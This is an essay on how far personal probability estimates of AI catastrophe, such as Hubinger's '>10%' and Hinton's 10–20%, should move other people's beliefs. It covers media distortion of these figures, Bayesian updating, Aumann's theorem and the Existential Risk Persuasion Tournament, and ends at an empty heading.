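# Whether personal probability estimates of catastrophic AI risk should persuade others

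## What people mean by their probability of AI catastrophe

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Many people who build AI or write about it will give a percentage when asked. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, citing a 2023 New York Times article, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. For years these figures circulated mostly inside the field, but in September 2026 one of them reached a much wider audience.

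On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people.

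Coxon gave no percentage, but Evan Hubinger did. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the research on whether AI systems do what people intend. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he replied that AI really could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He then clarified that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This was his own opinion, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* warned readers not to take it for an official Anthropic estimate.

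The next day Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked about the figure in an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who did much of the founding work on neural networks. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that 1% would be "very foolish", and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The last remark seems to undercut the second, since if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear what rules out 1%. Hinton probably meant that there are no grounds for being 99% sure that humanity will survive something it has never tried before. By the same argument, nobody should be 99% sure of extinction. A month later, in an interview relayed by Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), he said that the point of giving numbers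 is to say the risk is serious, without knowing how serious.

### How the 10% changed in retelling

Hubinger's sentence contains a speaker, a lower bound, an event and a deadline. Journalists altered nearly all of these within days.

L'Express attributed the figure to Coxon. So did a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), which also called Coxon a leading safety researcher, a description that fits Hubinger's job better than his. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, contradicts the article's text, which correctly credits Hubinger with a figure above 10% for the next decade. The headline seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline.

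Other coverage also changed "within the next decade" to "this decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* uses both versions, one in the summary and the other in the body. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post accurately but a few lines later restates it as a claim about 2030. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, omits "more than" from the headline and adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's post. Some outlets correctly identified the speaker and kept "more than", including CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

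If the danger were equal in every year, a 10% risk over ten years would come to between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030, so moving the deadline to then while keeping the number more than doubles the claim. The distortion is probably larger, because Hubinger is worried about systems that do not exist yet, which should put more of the risk in the later years. Dropping "more than" shrinks the claim instead, since someone who says "above 10%" may privately believe 12% or 60%.

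### What a bare number leaves out

Even an accurately quoted probability can leave much unclear, including which event it refers to. In an earlier interview that Fortune covered, Hinton put the chance that AI systems "will take over" at 10% to 20% and called it a wild guess. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* gives the same 10% to 20% as the chance of catastrophic harm, which he calls a gut feeling. Infobae gives it as the chance of human extinction in the coming decades. These are three different events. A takeover might leave people alive but permanently without power over their own future, which writers on the subject call disempowerment. A catastrophe might kill a billion people and leave the rest to recover. Someone who expects machines to take control and keep a few thousand humans alive could honestly report a p(doom) near zero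 if "doom" means extinction, or near 100% if it means losing control for good.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on the deadline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many expert forecasters are too vague to be held to account, asks for a measurable event and a date. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times, describes a project Tetlock is now involved in, where AI systems answer forecasting questions that specify both. In their forecasts, the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Without the dates, these figures would look like a disagreement between two forecasters.

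Speakers also change their own time frames. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that Hinton told *Newsnight* he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer. A 10% risk spread over ten years is about four times as large per year as a 10% risk spread over forty, so a listener who hears only "10%" both times misses that increase. In interviews after his resignation, Coxon discussed a different event and a shorter time frame. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he said things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027, but that current models carry no risk of extinction.

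The omission that causes the most trouble, I would guess for most readers, is the condition.

A person's probability of AI catastrophe depends on whether the figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence, and whether it assumes that anyone tries to prevent the disaster. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 20% chance of extinction if it arrives. She can truthfully say "20%" if she assumes superintelligence arrives, or "10%" if she doesn't assume this and ignores other routes to extinction. Two people with exactly her views could therefore appear to disagree by a factor of two.

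A person's estimate also depends on how likely they think prevention is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 30% if governments and companies do nothing and 5% if they act, and is 80% confident that they will act. His overall figure is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. Someone with the same view of the technology but more confidence that they will act would give a lower figure. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times article reason roughly this way, arguing that past doomsday scenarios mostly failed to happen because people and governments adjusted as problems emerged. Their low estimates may therefore assume the precautions that people with high estimates are asking for. Hubinger does not specify in his post whether his figure is overall or conditional, though the plain reading is that it is overall.

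### Credences, odds and accident rates

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If a woman has no preference between a bet that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of three red and seven white balls, her credence in rain is 0.3. A *prior* is the credence someone holds before considering a given piece of evidence. A doctor who knows only a patient's age might have a prior of 1% that the patient has a particular disease.

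*Odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The doctor's 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a test is positive for 80% of people with the disease and 8% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. The doctor's odds become 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 9%.

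*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on fifty days, and it rains on about ten of them, she is well calibrated at 20%.

According to NDTV Profit, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. Taken literally, that means odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could ever change his mind. He presumably means something looser. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) gives his view as "virtually no chance", which is a different and more defensible claim. A near-zero risk by 2030 also does not strictly contradict a risk above 10% by 2036.

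An insurer's accident rate is a different kind of number from any of these. Suppose an insurer has records of 200,000 similar drivers, 10,000 of whom made a claim last year, a rate of 5%. Another actuary with the same records would get the same rate, and could check whether it still holds against next year's claims. Shendruk draws this contrast with plane crashes, where the odds are based on a century of safety data, and concludes that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". Her table of public figures' estimates ranges from above 0% for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to above 95% for Yudkowsky, and gives no deadline for any of them.

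She is right that these figures aren't based on counts of past events, and Hinton, who calls his own estimate a wild guess and a gut feeling, would probably agree. Calling the figures meaningless, as she does, is a further claim. A historian can be 90% sure that a letter is a forgery based on its ink and handwriting, without a file of 200,000 similar letters (though philosophers dispute whether one-off events have probabilities at all). But without counts of past events, a p(doom) doesn't have the authority of an accident rate, and neither does Huang's estimate of zero.

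### What could move a reader

Here, "the author" means the person who states a probability, and "the reader" means the person deciding what to make of it. Does the author's figure give the reader a reason to change their mind, or does it only reflect the author's initial belief?

A person's probability of catastrophe does not show how far, or in which direction, their evidence should move someone else. Three people could all say 10% for different reasons. Anna started at 1% and found evidence 11 times more probable if humanity does not survive than if it does, which raised her odds from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9. Ben started at 50% and found evidence nine times more probable if humanity survives than if it does not, which lowered his odds to 1 to 9. Carl has always thought 10% and has no evidence either way. Suppose a reader starts at 1%, has seen none of this evidence, and would weigh it as they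 do. Anna's evidence would raise the reader's estimate to 10%, Ben's would lower it to about 0.1%, and Carl has none that would change it.

It helps to distinguish the number, the author's reasons for it, and the fact that an informed person is worried.

In the same post as his 10% estimate, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Coxon's main reason for concern is that companies under pressure to race will cut corners on oversight. Hinton's is that there will be no second chance if an AI takes control. Readers can investigate these reasons, ask other people in the field about them, and weigh them against the optimists' reply that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. These reasons don't depend on Hubinger's estimate, so the lack of a plan would be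 just as worrying if he had written 3% or 40%.

The worry itself is also a kind of evidence, at least when the worrier gives something up because of it. Coxon told Axios, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. This makes it hard to believe that he was talking up the company's value, a common suspicion about such warnings. The Los Angeles Times attributes another suspicion to cynics, that the big laboratories want regulation that would keep out new competitors. Hubinger said in public that his own employer has no plan for the central problem. Both men seem sincere, but sincere experts are often wrong, and Huang has a point when he says that a number does not become scientific because it comes from a scientist. Hinton answers that Huang wants to sell more chips.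 That is a fair reason to discount Huang's reassurance, but it is not evidence that the risk is high.

A number mainly adds information about how large the speaker thinks the risk is. "A serious risk" could mean one in a thousand or one in two, and people in the field who sound cheerful sometimes say, when pressed for a figure, that they think disaster is more likely than not. "Above 10%" rules out much of what a listener might otherwise have assumed. Harford is less sure that exchanging figures helps, and asks whether it is a way of starting serious conversations about AI or of avoiding them. The *Newsnight* interview gives his doubt some support. When Hinton confirmed that 10% did not seem unreasonable to him, Derbyshire said "Wow... oh my God." She had brought up the number herself, and he had just told her that nobody knows how to work it out, so the new information was that Hinton would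 not dismiss it.

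## How far one person's stated probability should move another

When Hinton declined to dismiss 10%, he gave his listeners a piece of evidence. A reader can treat an author's figure as the doctor treated a positive test:

new odds = old odds × P(author says this | catastrophe) / P(author says this | no catastrophe)

The vertical bar means "given", and the fraction is the likelihood ratio of the author's statement. If the author would say the same thing either way, the fraction is 1 and the reader should not change their estimate. This is roughly true of someone who says 10% because it sounds serious but not crazy.

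A probability estimate stated today can be evidence about a future catastrophe because both depend on facts that already hold, such as how hard it is to make a very capable AI system do what people intend. If those facts make catastrophe more likely, an author who has looked into them is more likely to give a high figure.

The philosophers Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept this rule as the correct standard but doubt that many people can follow it. To use it, a reader needs an opinion in advance about what the author would say in each case. They point out that if you have only just met a professor from Helsinki, you cannot already have had an opinion about what she would say. People therefore use shortcuts, which give very different answers.

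### Where the author started

Suppose an author puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. If she started at 1%, as Anna did, her evidence has multiplied her odds by 11. If she started at 20%, it has multiplied them by about 0.44, so on balance she has found reasons to worry less.

Suppose an author puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% and a reader puts it at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999. If the author's evidence raised her estimate from 1%, the same evidence should raise the reader's to about 1.1%. If it lowered hers from 20%, it should lower his to about 0.04%. These answers differ by a factor of about 25, and the reader can't tell which is right from the 10% figure alone.

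A very low estimate, such as 0.1%, can also justify moving a reader's estimate in either direction, depending on where its author began. If she began at 5%, her evidence would take a reader from 10% down to about 0.2%. But if she began at 0.01%, her evidence has raised her odds tenfold, and it should take the same reader from 10% up to about 53%.

A reader who knows an author's prior can divide it out of her stated probability. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, prove that under certain conditions he then ends up with the same probability as if he had seen her evidence himself, even though he never learns what it was. They note that people often reveal roughly where they began by saying something like "I used to think X, but now I think Y".

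Hinton explained how his view of the risk had changed in *Godfather of AI* (2025), an interview on Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary Of A CEO. He said that neural networks were so primitive twenty or thirty years ago that worrying about them outsmarting people seemed silly. He recognised the risk only a few years ago, when he came to think digital intelligence was far superior to biological intelligence. He gave no starting number, but listeners learned that his estimate had risen and roughly why, which they couldn't learn from his usual figure of 10% to 20% alone.

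### What the calculation takes for granted

A reader can estimate how far someone's evidence should move him by dividing her stated odds by her prior odds. This works if he knows her prior, her evidence is new to him, and she has judged its strength well. They must also be estimating the probability of the same event by the same deadline.

How far a reader should move depends on the author's prior, which the reader usually has to guess. Suppose the author puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, and a reader at 0.1% thinks the author is equally likely to have started at 1% or at 20%. Reaching 10% multiplies the author's odds by 11 in the first case and by 0.44 in the second. The reader should give the second case more weight, because people seldom find evidence strong enough to multiply their odds by 11, while a fall from 20% to 10% is unremarkable. A simple average of the two ratios,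 nearly 6, is therefore too high. Suppose that, if no catastrophe is coming, 5% of those who start at 1% end up at 10%, and 40% of those who start at 20% do. If a catastrophe is coming, the shares must be 11 times 5%, or 55%, and 0.44 times 40%, or about 18%. The author's statement is then only about 1.6 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming (73 against 45), so the reader should move from 0.1% to about 0.16%. These percentages are invented, but across a fairly wide range of cases, most people who say 10% probably started somewhere near it.

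The second assumption, that the evidence is new, fails most often in arguments about AI. Suppose the reader and the author both began at 1%, read the same essay, and came away at 10%, which multiplied their odds by about 11. If the reader then treats the author's figure as new evidence and multiplies his odds by 11 again, he reaches 55%. Doing the same for a friend who has also read the essay would take him to 93%, though he has no evidence beyond the essay he had already counted.

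If the reader and the author had found separate evidence of the same strength, 55% would have been right. Pettigrew and Weisberg give a less extreme example with election polls. A voter is 70% confident that most people favour Party X, and meets a rational person who is 80% confident. If the other person has seen the voter's polls plus some more, the voter should move to 80%. If she has seen entirely different polls, the voter should go higher than 80%, to about 90% if both began at 50%.

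When two people have the same evidence, one can still learn from how the other reads it. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists with the same data. Each is 75% sure that the data support a 60% chance of rain and 25% sure that they support a 40% chance, so both say 55%. When they compare notes, each becomes 90% sure that the data support 60%, and both move to 58%. However many colleagues agree with them, they can never pass 60%, because agreement is evidence only about how to read the data. Similarly, a reader who has already studied the arguments about superintelligence can learn from Hubinger's figure that a capable person found them persuasive. That should move the reader somewhat, but much less than hearing the arguments for the first time.

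Finally, the author may have overrated her evidence. Easwaran and colleagues suggest handling differences in reliability by raising a person's odds to a power. With a power of one half, a ratio of 11 shrinks to 3.3, and the reader at 0.1% moves to 0.33% instead of 1.1%. They also suggest finding a person's break-even point, which is the probability that person would state if nothing in particular had happened. A devoted basketball fan might by default give his team a 60% chance of winning, so hearing 60% from him is no reason for others to change their estimates, but hearing 55% is a reason to lower them.

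The break-even point, the estimate that should leave a listener's view unchanged, depends on who is speaking. For a writer who has predicted disaster for twenty years, it may be 90%. For Huang, who heads a chip company, it may be close to zero, so his "virtually no chance" is weak evidence of safety, but an estimate of 5% from him would be startling.

### Four ways to combine 1% and 10%

Suppose a reader at 1% meets an author at 10%. These are the results of four common rules.

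| Rule | Reader's new credence | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.5% | Each figure is equally likely to be the right one |
| Geometric mean of the odds | about 3.2% | Both judge the same evidence, equally well |
| Upco (multiply the odds) | about 0.11% | The author started at 50% and has separate evidence |
| Shared prior of 1%, new evidence | 10% | The author knows everything the reader knows, and more |

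The highest result is about 90 times the lowest, and the only thing that has changed is what the reader assumes about the author.

The plain average is easy to compute, but the result can depend on the order in which someone hears the estimates. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of someone at 30% who meets people at 50% and 80%. If she averages with each in turn, she ends at 60% or 52.5%, depending on whom she meets first. Averaging also nearly erases differences between low estimates. A reader at one in a million who hears 10% moves to about 5%, while a reader at 1% moves to 5.5%, although the first reader's initial estimate was ten thousand times lower. Pettigrew and Weisberg report another difficulty, which Dawid and colleagues proved in 1995. If you would adopt either of two experts' figures on hearing it alone, you cannot consistently plan to average them when they differ, unless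 you are certain they will never differ.

The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. For 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, this is about 1 to 30. The method gives substantial weight to very low figures, so the reader at one in a million moves only to about 0.03% when the other person's odds are 1 to 9. It gives too much weight to a figure of exactly zero, which makes the result zero whatever everyone else thinks. Neither this rule nor the average can produce a result above the higher of two people's figures, and two people who agree always keep the figure they started with.

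Averaging two people's probabilities can mislead when they have separate evidence, and this is the main reason Easwaran and colleagues propose Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". In an example they borrow from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage, and an equally good colleague who worked it out independently is 96% confident. The doctor should become more confident, even though his colleague is slightly less sure. Multiplying their odds, as Upco does, gives roughly 99.9%, which seems about right because it is very unlikely that both made a mistake.

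In its basic form, though, Upco treats 50% as neutral and any lower estimate as evidence against the claim, so a reader at 1% drops to about 0.11% after hearing an author say 10%. This is correct if the author started at 50%, but few people do. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that 50% would be right only for someone who knew nothing about the subject, and that everybody knows most technologies have not destroyed the world.

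Easwaran and colleagues offer the basic rule only as a rough guide and do not recommend it for such cases. They show how to change the break-even point, the stated probability that should leave yours unchanged, when people share background knowledge. Friends in Southern California who know that four days in five are sunny should take 80% as their break-even point for a sunny Saturday. They also warn that the rule's result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you it is either 8 or 9 April, with a 50% chance of each. If you apply the basic rule only to the question "is it 8 April or not?", you stay at 1 in 365 despite what she told you. Applying the rule to a list of all 365 days fixes this, but for AI risk there is no agreed list of the ways the century could go.

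Moving from 1% to 10% because someone else says 10% is complete deference. It makes sense if two people pool what they know and settle on 1%, and then only one of them investigates further and arrives at 10%. The other should then adopt 10% too. Some of what laboratory staff say about their own unreleased models may fit this case, but most of their views about superintelligence do not, because nobody has built it.

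A reader can also go wrong by applying a likelihood ratio directly to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if controlling superintelligence is hard and 1% if it is easy, and he is 10% sure that it is hard. His overall figure is 3.9%. He then hears evidence that is 11 times more probable if control is hard than if it is easy. Applying the 11 to his 3.9% would give about 31%, which is more than he would think the risk was even if he were certain that control was hard. If he applies it to the question of difficulty instead, he becomes 55% sure that control is hard, and his overall figure rises to 17%. Easwaran and colleagues make the same point about a coin of unknown bias. Pettigrew and Weisberg's theorem is also about opinions on underlying chances, whereas an ordinary p(doom) is an opinion about a single event.

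### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann published *Agreeing to Disagree*, a paper whose result seems to rule out disagreement over the probability of AI catastrophe. He proved that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

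The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between the two people, called here the shared picture. This leaves open what the first person has learned privately. In every case it allows, her credence must be the same, say 10%, since otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. So her average credence over the whole shared picture, calculated from the prior, is also 10%. If the second person's figure is 2%, the same reasoning gives an average of 2%. But they have the same prior and the same shared picture, so there is only one average, and their figures cannot differ.

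In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis explained how people can come to agree, which Aumann's theorem does not do. They showed that if there are finitely many possibilities, two people with a common prior will reach the same credence after finitely many rounds of announcing their credences and updating on each other's.

A person can give someone else new information by repeating the same probability. Suppose someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and there is a prize if it is a 3 or a 4. Mia learns only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Tom learns only whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8, or is the 9. The card is the 1. Mia says the chance of a prize is one third, and Tom says one half. Mia reconsiders and repeats "one third". If the card had been the 4, she would have worked that out from Tom's answer and would now be certain of the prize.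 Since she is not, Tom rules out the 4 and moves to one third as well.

People who share figures for p(doom) rarely go back and forth revising them. They announce a number once, often to a journalist, and the other person answers months later or not at all. Even a repeated exchange of numbers can leave important facts unshared. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, Mia sees one and Tom sees the other, and the question is whether the coins match. Each says 50%, and repeating it teaches them nothing. If they told each other "heads" or "tails", they would know the answer. Two researchers who both say 10% might likewise have facts that would settle the matter if they shared them.

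The more serious obstacle is the assumption of a common prior. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another founder of modern neural networks, have known each other since LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, and each knows what the other thinks. On The Diary Of A CEO, Hinton said LeCun believes that people will always stay in control, and called that position extreme. If both men are honest and reason perfectly, Aumann's theorem implies that either they began with different priors or their figures are not quite common knowledge. After years of public argument, the first explanation looks far more likely, unless at least one of them is reasoning badly. The theorem does not determine which prior anyone should have, and it gives a reader whose estimate is 0.1% no reason to move towards someone whose estimate has always been 10%.

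### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have a related dispute about what to do when someone who seems just as competent as you, and has the same evidence, reaches a different conclusion. They call such a person an epistemic peer.

Adam Elga and David Christensen argue that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Christensen's best-known example, which Easwaran and colleagues retell, is a restaurant bill that five friends agree to split evenly with a 20% tip. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. They are equally good at arithmetic, so it would be odd for the first to conclude that the second must have made the mistake. Both should become much less confident in their answers until someone checks with a calculator.

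Thomas Kelly replies that you should go by your total evidence, which includes the bill as well as the two opinions. If the answer really is $43, the two opinions roughly cancel, and the numbers on the bill support the woman who said $43. Kelly also objects that splitting the difference treats a careful reasoner and a careless one alike once they have met, although only one of them handled the evidence properly.

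The obvious answer to Kelly is that the diner who made the mistake also believes her arithmetic is right, so neither diner can tell which of them slipped. This answer seems strong in the restaurant case, where both have long records of getting sums right and errors are random. It is less clear that two people who disagree about AI risk are peers. Elga himself thought that in tangled moral and political disputes, opponents usually disagree about so many related questions that neither has reason to count the other as a peer. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% probably also disagree about how fast AI will improve, how well governments react to danger, and whether goals that arise in training are likely to be harmful.

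The dispute between Kelly and Elga hardly matters for many readers. Someone who has never examined the arguments about superintelligence has no assessment of his own, so even on Kelly's view the opinions of others are most of the evidence he has. The dispute matters more for someone who has studied the arguments closely and found them weak. She should still ask why capable people who read the same arguments were persuaded, and take somewhat more seriously the possibility that she missed something. The same applies to someone who finds the arguments overwhelming and learns that LeCun does not.

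Pettigrew and Weisberg use the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between a *database* expert, who has facts you lack, and an *analyst* expert, who is better at drawing conclusions from facts you both have. Hubinger is a database expert on whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, so outsiders should largely take his word on that. He is mainly an analyst on how likely extinction is in the next decade, and deferring to him there requires some reason to think his judgement on such questions is good, which a record of past forecasts might provide.

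### Authority and pointers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not defer to these estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they write that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". They say that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for their evidence.

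This is true, but their example relies heavily on how improbable an alien landing is to begin with. If a reader puts the probability at one in a million and gives their announcement a likelihood ratio of 11, he arrives at about one in 91,000, which is still too low to change what he does that day. They are also computer scientists with no special knowledge of astronomy. If the heads of several space agencies made the same announcement, most people would be alarmed well before they saw any data.

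Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument later in the essay. They suspect that forecasts about AI mostly reflect the priors people had when they joined the field, since there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind. They add that believing AI can transform the world is itself a reason to become an AI researcher. If they are right, many researchers would give a worrying figure whether or not catastrophe is coming, so the likelihood ratio of their statements is close to 1. The same reasoning would remove most of the value of confident low figures from people who have always thought the danger absurd. Hinton is at least a partial exception, since he changed his mind after decades of working on the technology that now worries him.

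Alexander takes nearly the opposite view on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines someone who has a long argument that the risk is low and hears that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 20%. The person complains that a probability isn't a counterargument. Alexander compares citing Bengio's figure to telling a climate sceptic that climatologists believe global warming is real. He thinks both statements should carry some weight because, though not arguments themselves, they point to arguments that persuaded people who know the subject.

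He is right that an expert's opinion can be evidence before the expert explains it, as when people take a doctor's advice. But the comparison with climatologists makes Bengio's figure look like stronger evidence than it is. Climatologists have temperature records, testable physical models, and many separate lines of measurement. If the world were not warming, nearly all of them would be very unlikely to say it was, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is enormous. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 20% thinks it probably will not happen, and would give the same estimate in many worlds where no catastrophe occurs.

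Hearing the climatologists say that warming is real can also hardly make anyone less inclined to believe it. Bengio's 20% could reasonably raise or lower a reader's own estimate, depending on his initial estimate and the evidence he found.

Someone's stated probability should also move a reader less if the reader already knows the evidence behind it. A reader who has worked through Bengio's papers has most of the evidence behind his 20% estimate, so the number mainly adds Bengio's judgement that the case is strong. Alexander himself says that a probability does not show how much evidence or effort lies behind it, and that anyone who wants to know can ask. Here he concedes a good deal to Narayanan and Kapoor, because how far a reader should move depends on that evidence and effort.

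### Hinton's two figures

Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% shows how hard it can be to tell whether a stated probability already takes other people's opinions into account. In June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, he said that he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50%. He explained that he does not usually say so because other people think it is lower, and that 10% to 20% is a plausible figure once he allows for the opinions of everybody he knows.

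A year later, on The Diary Of A CEO, he explained the same range differently, as a gut feeling based on the hope that enough clever people with enough resources will find a way to build AI that never wants to harm anyone. A listener who knows only the range cannot tell that he had already lowered his estimate from a much higher one.

It is reasonable for Hinton to take his colleagues' views seriously, and Elga and Christensen would approve. But a reader who combines Hinton's adjusted figure with the colleagues' own figures counts each colleague twice, once directly and once through Hinton. Suppose Hinton privately thinks 50% and two colleagues each think 5%. He averages the three and announces 20%. A reader who then averages 20%, 5% and 5% gets 10%, half the 20% he would have got by averaging their private views.

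Double counting can also make people too confident. Easwaran and colleagues describe a woman who is 80% sure of something and has two friends who are each 60% sure, all on separate evidence. If she multiplies the odds, she correctly arrives at 90%. But if the friends have already combined their estimates in the same way, each will tell her 69%, and multiplying the odds will take her to 95%. She can correct for this by giving each friend half the weight, but only if she knows they have talked. Researchers who discuss AI risk often talk to one another, and some of the people whose views Hinton allows for have probably adjusted their own figures after hearing his.

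A reader who wants to learn from Hinton's evidence should start with Hinton's figure of above 50% and count other people's opinions separately. The reader would still need to know how worried Hinton was before he changed his mind, and which of Hinton's reasons the reader has already heard.

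## What surveys and persuasion tournaments show about expert estimates

A reader who hears one person's estimate usually has to guess where that person started and what evidence has changed their estimate since. Researchers can learn more from groups by collecting people's estimates, having them exchange arguments for months, and then asking again. This exchange should bring the estimates closer together if the participants disagreed because they had different evidence, but most of the gap should remain if they had different priors.

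### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran the best-known exercise of this kind from June to October 2022. It is called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and similar threats. (Some of the institute's posts swap these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.)

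The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Experts and superforecasters then discussed the questions in separate teams, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, participants read another team's summary of its arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction, because nobody could collect the money if it happened, and if it didn't, forecasters would have to wait until 2100. The institute paid for accuracy on short-range questions and gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For questions beyond 2030, it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters also predict what other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more the closer they get. The hope is that people who predict others' forecasts well also understand the evidence well.

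Among both superforecasters and experts, the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. But Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that the superforecasters beat the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

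These were the median forecasts on AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
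| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. But it came from only 29 experts, whose estimates differed from each other more than the two groups' medians did. A quarter of them said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more, which is nearly fifty times as high. All but two gave answers between roughly 0.1% and near certainty.

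The superforecasters disagreed even more. Excluding those who answered exactly zero, the highest estimate of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. For extinction by 2030, the median was one in a million, but estimates ranged from zero to 21.9% before the discussions began, according to a comment by a member of the institute's staff on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The superforecasters' 0.38% figure for extinction is therefore a median, not a view they shared.

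The table also suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast for 2100 by its median catastrophe forecast gives a crude estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would cause extinction. The result is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, so both groups seem to have thought that a catastrophe would probably leave survivors, and to have put similar odds on it. Some teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. That is a decent argument against extinction, but it explains little of the gap between the groups.

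The superforecasters and the experts disagreed partly about when powerful AI will arrive, but that leaves a good part of the gap between their extinction estimates unexplained. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that someone builds artificial general intelligence by 2070, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six. When the institute instead defined the arrival of powerful AI by very fast economic growth, the ratio fell to three. Extending the deadline to 2200 reduced it to about two on either definition.

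The discussions hardly brought the groups closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite financial incentives for persuading others.

### Why lasting disagreement points to priors

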